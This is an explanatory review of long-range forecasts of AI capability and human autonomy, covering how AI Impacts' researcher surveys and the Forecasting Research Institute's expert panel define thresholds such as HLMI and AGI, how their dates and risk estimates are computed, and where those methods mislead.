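# Long-range forecasts of AI capability and human autonomy over the coming century

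## What a long-range forecast of AI has to predict

A long-range forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) predicts what AI systems will be able to do in ten, fifty or a hundred years, how widely people will use them, and how much control people will keep over their own lives. Computer scientists, economists, philosophers and professional forecasters all make such forecasts. Their dates often differ by decades, partly because they disagree about the future and partly because they are predicting different events.

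The question of whether AI assistants will make most household decisions by 2075 involves four predictions. The first is that somebody will build an assistant that can reliably handle decisions such as paying bills, choosing an insurer, ordering food and arranging care for an elderly parent (capability). The second is that most households will acquire one and connect it to their bank accounts and medical records (deployment). The third is that the people in those households will let it decide instead of only asking it for suggestions (delegation). The fourth is that, if enough of them do, shops, insurers and public offices will reorganise around assistants, with effects on prices, jobs and habits far beyond any one home (transformation).

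Delegation and transformation also affect each other. A family that hands its electricity bill to an AI assistant in 2040 does so freely. By 2075 the electricity company may deal only with assistants, and a family that wants to handle the bill itself may have no practical way to do so.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between capability, deployment and transformation. In this review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, the capability stage begins when the first system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when that ability is part of widely used products or working routines. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security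 on a significant scale.

Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, loosely, AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. Suppose a laboratory finishes such a system in 2030. Its owner may hold it back for legal or strategic reasons. Hospitals need regulatory approval before they can use it, firms have to settle who is liable for its mistakes, and manual work can't be automated until robots can do it. Employment statistics might then show little effect until 2045, and both forecasters would have been right. Factory owners waited decades for the productivity gains from electricity, although Sarma and colleagues caution that software spreads faster than earlier technologies did and that a sufficiently capable system might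 speed up its own adoption.

The framework does not settle disagreements about what will happen, such as when the economist doubts that anyone will build such a system by 2030 or the computer scientist expects mass unemployment by 2032. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of such disagreements by surveying American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude assistant. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by that year. Yet in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar. The groups differed mainly over capability, and much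 less over how capability would affect employment. Anthropic's staff are hardly neutral judges of how fast AI will improve, but the survey compares what people believe, so their bias is part of what it measures.

Forecasters can assume a large advance in AI capability and still predict only modest economic transformation. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records on short-range questions). The economists gave a 14% probability to "rapid" progress by 2030, meaning AI that does years of research in days and acts with the independence of a chief executive. If that happened, they expected US labour force participation (the share of working-age people in work or looking for it) to be 59.3% in 2030, down from about 61.9% at the time of the survey.

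Some forecasts deliberately predict only capability. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers make over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, they project success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at a quality that is just sufficient. They don't predict who will use the systems or for what. An assistant that handled twenty household matters a month at 88% success would get two or three of them wrong, and many families would still handle the mortgage themselves.

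### Three thresholds: HLMI, full automation of labor and AGI

The dates that newspapers quote most often come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, so the forecasts don't account for the possibility of, for example, a war that shuts laboratories for a decade.

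Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that for any job, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. For both terms, AI Impacts asked about feasibility, so most people could still be working after the world passes either threshold.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the two events should fall close together, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Yet respondents have put them far apart in every round. In the latest, the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL, according to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, but they note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Respondents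 asked about FAOL also first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then of an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job just beforehand may well lead them to give a later date for all jobs.

The questionnaire is a more reliable source for these definitions than the RAND review. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the review, with people directing and checking the work, and two mistakes about definitions remained. The chapter on definitions gives HLMI in an older wording, from a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical human. The summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The second mistake is more harmful because it wrongly attributes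 the gap between the two dates to the time firms need to adopt the machines.

AGI has no standard threshold. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other definitions in their list require a system to form and pursue complex goals by itself, or to automate nearly all AI research. "Transformative AI" means AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, so forecasting when it will arrive means predicting when that change will happen.

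When AGI is forecast to arrive can depend on how strictly it is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of the 103 researchers in an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews said AGI already existed. The poll's definition required only that a system do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person. The poll was small and its respondents were different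 people, so the definitions cannot explain the whole difference. Still, the same system could meet the Cybernews definition and fail the institute's because it doesn't outperform a 90th-percentile accountant, or because it costs ten times as much as one.

### Human autonomy and collective control

None of these thresholds determines how much people will decide for themselves. Human autonomy, which many writers call "agency", is a person's ability to form their own judgements, make decisions based on them and act on those decisions. Collective control is people's ability to steer together what happens to them, through markets, states and other institutions.

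An AI assistant can strengthen one part of a person's autonomy and weaken another. A woman who moves to a country whose language she reads badly might have her assistant translate letters from the tax office, find her a cheaper flat and draft a complaint to her landlord. This would give her options she lacked before. Ten years later, she might still be unable to read a lease because she never had to learn. She would then have no way to check the assistant's advice if it failed or if its maker took a commission from landlords. A forecaster would report a gain in her autonomy by counting the options open to her, but a loss by testing her judgement without the assistant.

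Polls rarely separate these two measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI will make people better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next twenty years. Among experts, 58.3% expected people to get better, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. Respondents could reasonably have pictured people deciding with an AI assistant or without one, which may explain some of the gap between experts and the public.

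Individual autonomy and collective control can also change independently. If three companies supplied the assistants for a whole country, each family might still make the final decision on every purchase while the companies steered the market through their rankings and defaults. A parliament that banned assistants from signing loans would be exercising collective control by taking a choice away from individuals. AI Impacts' best-known risk question is about collective control, since it concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Humanity could avoid that outcome even if a great many people could not manage their affairs without help.

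### Medians, conditional forecasts and calibration

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Forecasters need them because two people can reach the same overall probability for different reasons, and the same news should then change their forecasts by different amounts. In the household question, suppose Ana thinks it 90% likely that a good enough assistant will exist by 2075. If it exists, she gives 70% to most households having one, and if they have one, 40% to their letting it make most decisions. Multiplying these gives about 25%. Ben doubts the technology more but expects people to delegate gladly, so his figures are 60%, 70% and 60%, which also give about 25%. If a company releases an assistant in 2040 that clearly meets the standard, and their other estimates stay the same, Ana's forecast rises to 28% and Ben's to 42%.

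Conditional forecasts show which developments to watch. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave an 8% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The estimate rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

A person's median forecast is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance. A group's median forecast is usually the middle of its members' answers, but AI Impacts calculates it differently in its surveys. Each respondent supplied three pairs of a year and a probability, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set, and the published date is the year in which the average of all the curves reaches 50%. For example, suppose three forecasters have 50% years of 2032, 2040 and 2110, and give the event a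 70%, 50% and 5% chance of happening by 2040. The middle answer is 2040, but the average probability for that year is only about 42%, so the group's date falls later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both fitting the curves and combining them depend on the analyst's judgement.

A median year is easy to misread when it depends on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median year was 2050 if that happens. Treating the panel's medians as one person's views, which is a simplification, the overall probability of agreement is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The range is also wide. On the same condition, the experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

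Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated if about seventy happen and overconfident if only fifty do. A single event is almost no evidence of calibration, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten.

The chief difficulty with a forecast for 2100 is that it can't be checked in time. A forecast made in 2026 has to wait 74 years for a result, long after governments have used it to plan schools and pensions, and even then the result is a single event. The obvious substitute is to score the same people on nearer questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did slightly worse on questions about 2025 than those who expected it later, but the difference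 was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year and still differ by decades about later developments, so a good short-range record lends only weak support to anyone's view of 2075.

Forecasts can also change the outcome. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the pace of chip-making that the industry turned into a target. Forecasts that people will lose control could instead help prevent what they predict. For example, a credible warning that families will lose the ability to manage their own money may turn out wrong if it leads a government to teach money management in schools.

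### The kinds of evidence

Some researchers survey AI specialists about these questions, or put the same questions repeatedly to panels and prediction platforms, where organisers can score the forecasts. Others ask invited experts for written opinions about human control. Analysts extend past trends in AI performance or build models of economic growth, and scenario writers describe one possible future in detail, usually without giving a probability. Researchers also check old forecasts against what happened, using material from long-running projects such as the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford University. Data from deployed systems show what people already delegate, and experiments test how reliance on an assistant affects judgement. Theoretical arguments reach furthest ahead, particularly about collective control, and are the hardest to test. Sarma and colleagues observe that most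 forecasting methods predict capability, and few directly predict deployment or transformation. The evidence on delegation and autonomy comes mainly from opinion polls, experiments and argument.

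## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, so its surveys show both what researchers expect and how quickly their expectations change. The 2023 survey is the best documented, and many commonly cited forecast dates come from it.

### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. By its count, 15% took part, for a total of 2,778 respondents. Using publication as the test of expertise kept the organisers from picking people whose views they already knew, but it also left out engineers who build AI systems without publishing papers.

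Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people worried about AI had no special reason to accept. AI Impacts also paid respondents about $50 each and sent many reminders to attract people without a strong interest in the subject.

AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, which let it cover more topics without a longer questionnaire. The questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were answered by 1,714 people, and those about full automation of labor (FAOL) by 774. Each respondent also estimated when AI would be able to do four of 39 specific tasks, so every task received about 250 estimates. Because AI Impacts randomly assigned the versions of each question, large differences between versions must come from the questions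 and not from the people.

A low response rate would distort the results if people who fear AI were more likely to answer. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page, so few left when the questions turned to extinction. AI Impacts also compared respondents with people who had ignored the invitation. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. Grace and colleagues reported in their preprint that the Asian-educated respondents expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

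The most convincing check uses only the respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very capable machines. Their median probability of human extinction or a comparable disaster was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so the figure can't be due to respondents strongly worried about AI. However, the check doesn't show how the 85% who never took part would have answered.

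### The dates

Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labor (FAOL), the 10% date was 2037 and the 50% date was 2116. In the 2022 round, the 50% dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL.

For the 39 tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a system to do the task in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song that passes for a hit artist's. They gave 33 of the tasks, including folding laundry, at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to take longer included wiring a new house (17 years), writing a high-quality machine-learning paper (19), proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal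 (22) and solving a famous open problem such as those with a Millennium Prize (27).

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecast dates for individual tasks moved earlier by one year on average, compared with 13 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years for full automation of labor (FAOL). ChatGPT launched between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading much more than their expectations about particular tasks.

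### From individual answers to a single date

AI Impacts asked its timing questions in two forms. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that the event would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averaged all the curves. Each curve starts at zero in the year of the survey and rises smoothly towards 100%, with two adjustable numbers that set its shape and stretch.

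This example uses three invented respondents in 2023. To keep the arithmetic simple, their probability curves have the same shape and differ only in their time scale, θ. The probability after *t* years is 1 − (1 + *t*/θ)e^(−*t*/θ).

| Respondent | Answers | θ | Probability by 2057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 10% in 3 years, 50% in 10, 90% in 23 | 6 | 98% |
| Tom | 10% in 13 years, 50% in 40, 90% in 93 | 24 | 41% |
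| Ines | 1% within 10 years, 5% within 20, 20% within 50 | 60 | 11% |

The three probabilities for 2057 average 50%, so the group's date is 2057, although no respondent named that year. Mira's 50% year is 2033, Tom's is 2063, and Ines never gave one. Her curve reaches 50% around 2124, but that date comes only from the choice of a gamma curve, since it is half a century after the last year on her questionnaire. Every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, so the method also cannot represent a respondent who thinks the event may never happen.

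The average is much more sensitive to some people's forecasts than to others'. If Mira moved her 50% year from 2033 to 2024, the group's date would move only about a year earlier, because her forecast is already nearly certain by the 2050s. If Tom moved his 50% year ten years earlier and changed his other answers in proportion, the group's date would fall to about 2051.

The form of the question moves the forecast date by more than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2023, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents were given probabilities and asked for years, and 34 years away when they were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight them equally. The drop between surveys is still real, since both surveys used both forms and even the later of the two 2023 dates was earlier than the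 combined date from 2022.

### The gap between tasks and jobs

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines a better than 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2075, but a less than 50% chance of being able to do every job. The dates at which the two forecasts reach 50% are 69 years apart, a gap that needs explaining because jobs are made of tasks.

The gap looks larger in years than in probabilities. The 10% dates are only ten years apart, but the average curve for FAOL then takes 79 years to climb from 10% to 50%. At about half a percentage point a year, a difference of five points can move the date by a decade. This slow climb magnifies the disagreement but doesn't explain it.

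Grace and colleagues point out that if respondents had the same event in mind under both names, the gap is a framing effect. In that case, nobody should treat either date as the researchers' considered view. The order of the questions could explain the gap, since respondents dated FAOL just after thinking about the hardest occupation to automate. Their most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, which are close to their own work. If thinking about hard cases produces more careful answers, then 2047 is the less careful estimate and planners should lean towards a later date.

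Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without disruption. That difference could explain much of the gap if researchers thought a major disruption, such as a large war, was quite likely. The 2047 date would then apply only if no such disruption occurred, so a government could not use it as an overall forecast.

Grace and colleagues suspect, from testing the questions, that respondents also read the definitions loosely. Some may have considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. That would be a mistake, because the definition of HLMI covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI Impacts Survey*. If many respondents made this mistake, 2047 is closer to a date for office work. A household could then expect a machine that handles its insurance decades before one that can bathe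 an elderly parent. Other respondents may have taken FAOL to mean that firms had actually replaced their workers, despite the instructions. In that case, 2116, and therefore the gap between the two dates, partly reflects how slowly they expected firms to adopt machines.

AI Impacts also asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they entered it. Extending those answers at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because the method takes one area at a time and machines can't do everything until the slowest area is finished. AI Impacts could learn more by giving the assumption of undisrupted science to a random half of the people who answer about FAOL. Until someone does, a date from these surveys means little without the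 question respondents were asked.

### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

AI Impacts used three versions of its best-known question about the worst outcomes, which concerned extinction or permanent disempowerment. One version limited the period to a hundred years. AI Impacts also asked all respondents a separate question about "extremely bad" results of HLMI. The medians were 5%, except for one version at 10%. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%.

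Most respondents had mixed expectations about HLMI. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts framed the question. Grace replied that half of the respondents had already considered everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction, and that different versions of the question produced similar answers. This fairly answers the charge that one phrase created the result, but it is a weaker answer to the broader worry that people who rarely think in small probabilities will write 5% for anything they consider unlikely but can't rule out. Grace calls the figures rough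 estimates.

The answers are hard to apply to human autonomy, because a researcher who expects people to die out and one who expects them to live on under the control of machines could give the same figure. Researchers were also asked how much concern various developments over the next thirty years deserve, and those answers are more informative. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 77% of respondents thought large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and around 70% thought the same about authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. Fewer than half were as worried about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Judging by these answers, researchers worry more about people losing control to other people who use AI than to AI itself.

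### How the answers have changed

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran the oldest survey still in wide use, polling four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined HLMI less strictly than AI Impacts did later. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) gives their overall median as 2040, with group medians between 2040 and 2050. The group means were much later, up to 2097, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000. AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging probabilities instead of years, so no single respondent can shift the date by centuries.

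AI Impacts' own series begins in 2016. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*, report that researchers in that round expected AI to be better than people at driving trucks by 2027, at retail work by 2031 and at surgery by 2053. Grace told them to treat such guesses as only weak evidence. A separate team surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, including some from the 2016 round, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. But that team changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes, so its dates don't belong in the same series.

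| Year of answers | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues and the last from Portfolio. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. The 2024 figure fits an old complaint that forecasters always place advanced AI 15 to 25 years away. Almost all of the drop came after 2022. AI Impacts extended its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, but researchers from the old and the new venues held similar views, so the wider sample doesn't explain the drop.

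For the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 authors in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, a rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts asked respondents which global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

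AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so the 2042 date may already differ considerably from what the same people now think. This is less of a problem for panels such as the one run by the Forecasting Research Institute, because they survey their members regularly.

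In mathematics, AI may already be well ahead of the 2023 forecasts. Respondents' answers that year imply a 50% chance that AI will produce publishable theorems by about 2045 and solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by about 2050. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026), a survey that began among graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records the announcement in September 2026 of an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. In October, OpenAI released more than 700 solutions to other open problems. The solutions may turn out to be wrong, and a 50% date allows for early arrival. But if even a small part of this work holds up, AI produced publishable theorems almost two decades before the researchers' 50% date. The mathematics survey closed just before the October release, which its organisers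 warned might already have changed many respondents' minds.

### The reasoning behind the numbers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a better view of the reasons behind researchers' forecasts than a questionnaire that collects only dates. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about whether AI will take over AI research and then improve faster and faster. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine at universities. Anyone who expects such an "intelligence explosion" has good reason to expect HLMI early. AI Impacts' respondents were divided on the argument for it in 2023, and the median respondent thought it had roughly an even chance of being correct.

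Seventeen of the 25 described a similar path, in which AI systems become very good at programming, then carry out parts of research projects under human direction, and finally run whole projects alone. People at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to get there. One of them noted that AI can complete increasingly long programming tasks and estimated that after another five doublings in length, it might be able to handle projects of 40 working hours. Another said that people inside the companies had heard many arguments about what AI would never do and had then seen them proved wrong.

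The academics more often saw major obstacles. A doctoral student argued that current models can produce plausible small ideas but not the rare one that changes a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. Fifteen interviewees, including several who expected fast progress, similarly distinguished choosing what to investigate from carrying out the work. Eleven named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. Playtech reports that 52.4% of researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough.

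Habit and self-interest also affect what people are willing to predict. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces university scientists' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising. The author now finds it very hard to name a concrete task that researchers are confident is far off. One interviewee feared that an academic who talked about an intelligence explosion would look like a crackpot. Sceptical interviewees replied that companies that depend on investors have every reason to exaggerate.

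Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, some of whom they found through professional contacts and recommendations. Because the sample was not random, the counts can't be taken to represent the views of the field. The division they describe is still relevant to AI Impacts' dates. The leading companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts recruits, and the organisers of the 2024 round believe that their sample contains too few company researchers. If those researchers generally expect faster progress, as the interviews suggest, a sample with more of them would have produced an earlier date than 2042. That date would not necessarily have been more accurate, because company researchers have the closest view of the newest systems but work for the companies that sell them, which may bias their forecasts.

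## Forecasting panels, tournaments and prediction platforms

AI Impacts' surveys collect researchers' predicted dates but don't show which researchers forecast well. Organisers of forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly, and tournaments and prediction platforms score participants' forecasts against what happens. Organisers have now checked some of these forecasts and found that AI usually advanced faster than the forecasters expected.

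### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run monthly rounds, called waves, through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute chose prominent people whom governments would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of any profession.

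About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their record therefore comes mainly from short-range questions about world politics, which are quite different from questions about AI in 2075.

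For many quantities, panelists give a low, a middle and a high estimate. The median expert's middle estimate was that generative AI will assist 18% of American working hours in 2030. The low estimate was 9%, meaning that this expert sees a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%. Murphy and colleagues used such answers to attribute about half of the spread in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The range would therefore still be wide if the experts agreed.

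Forecasts hardly differ between the professions on LEAP's panel. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. In interviews by Field and colleagues, company researchers did expect faster progress than academics, but only 20 of LEAP's experts worked for the five leading AI companies, probably too few to reveal such a difference.

### AGI, hard problems and daily life

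In the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most panelists will agree that AGI exists under its strict definition. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050.

The institute also repeated a question from its first wave about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. It used a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised, which runs up to a "technology of the epoch", comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will be a "technology of the century", like electricity, and a 35% chance that it will rank higher. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. The superforecasters'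 most common choice rose from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century".

Experts disagree much more about particular technical challenges. The median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. If the Navier–Stokes solution announced in September 2026 is correct, AI reached this milestone 14 years before 2040. Of the experts the institute asked about medicine, the most optimistic quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to earn more than half of the sales revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter expected less than a tenth.

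Forecasts of everyday use depend on what people choose to do as well as on what AI can do. The median expert expected 15% of adults to use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030, up from 6% in 2025, and 30% by 2040. The median expert also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, and AI to consume 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, compared with about 1% at the time of the survey.

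By the eighth wave, 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems over the next twenty years, but 68.4% thought it would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Only 48.6% of the public expected better problem-solving, and the public was almost as pessimistic as the experts about relationships.

In the ninth and tenth waves, between May and July 2026, forecasters answered some questions twice, first assuming slow AI progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and its companion piece on benefits, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

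| Median expert forecast | Recent value | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $21 billion (2025) | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | – | 2% | 10% |

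The gap between the last two columns may not be due to faster AI alone, because a world with rapid progress by 2030 probably differs in other ways too, such as having avoided a major war. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts, since people who ask for them usually want to know about causes.

In their written reasons, many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. They also expected average life satisfaction worldwide, 5.44 on a ten-point scale in 2025, to rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. Some thought AI might leave people without a sense of purpose.

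The institute also asked how much the average American chatbot user would want to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median expert's answer was about $450 for 2026 and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. A high price could mean that AI gives people valuable new options, or that they can no longer manage without it. Panelists added that a minority of very heavy users raises the average.

Two forecasts concern collective control. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but the suspension didn't meet the forecast's terms because the company had already released them. Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's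 eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040, citing better tools for surveillance and censorship.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

No measurement can settle whether AGI exists, so organisers can score forecasts about it by declaring in advance that the right answer is whatever a chosen group of people says at a later date. LEAP's AGI question uses this method, called intersubjective resolution, so each answer depends on what the panelist believes about both AI and the panel. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, but expects most colleagues to deny it for another ten years, should answer 2045.

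One result from the first wave shows how easily such answers can be misread. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one fit best. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days. Murphy and colleagues originally reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, and others repeated the claim.

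The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote share for "rapid" is the weighted average, 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. If she had the same expectations about the panel but answered 23%, that would imply she thought rapid progress was only about 5% likely.

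The best answer depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalises the square of each error, which favours the weighted average. A rule that penalised the absolute error would favour 20%, the share in the likelier case. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. The 23% therefore combines answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

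The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format on the grounds that a direct question about the speed of progress has no agreed answer to score against. It also noted that its main findings did not depend on this result. titotal accepted this but recommended also asking each expert for their own probability. That seems right, since readers who want to know what experts believe can use a forecast even if nobody can score it.

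Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, raised another problem in a comment on the same post. Even the slow scenario for 2030 includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes, while forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. An expert who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no matching option, and may have taken that scenario as a sign of what a cautious person ought to expect.

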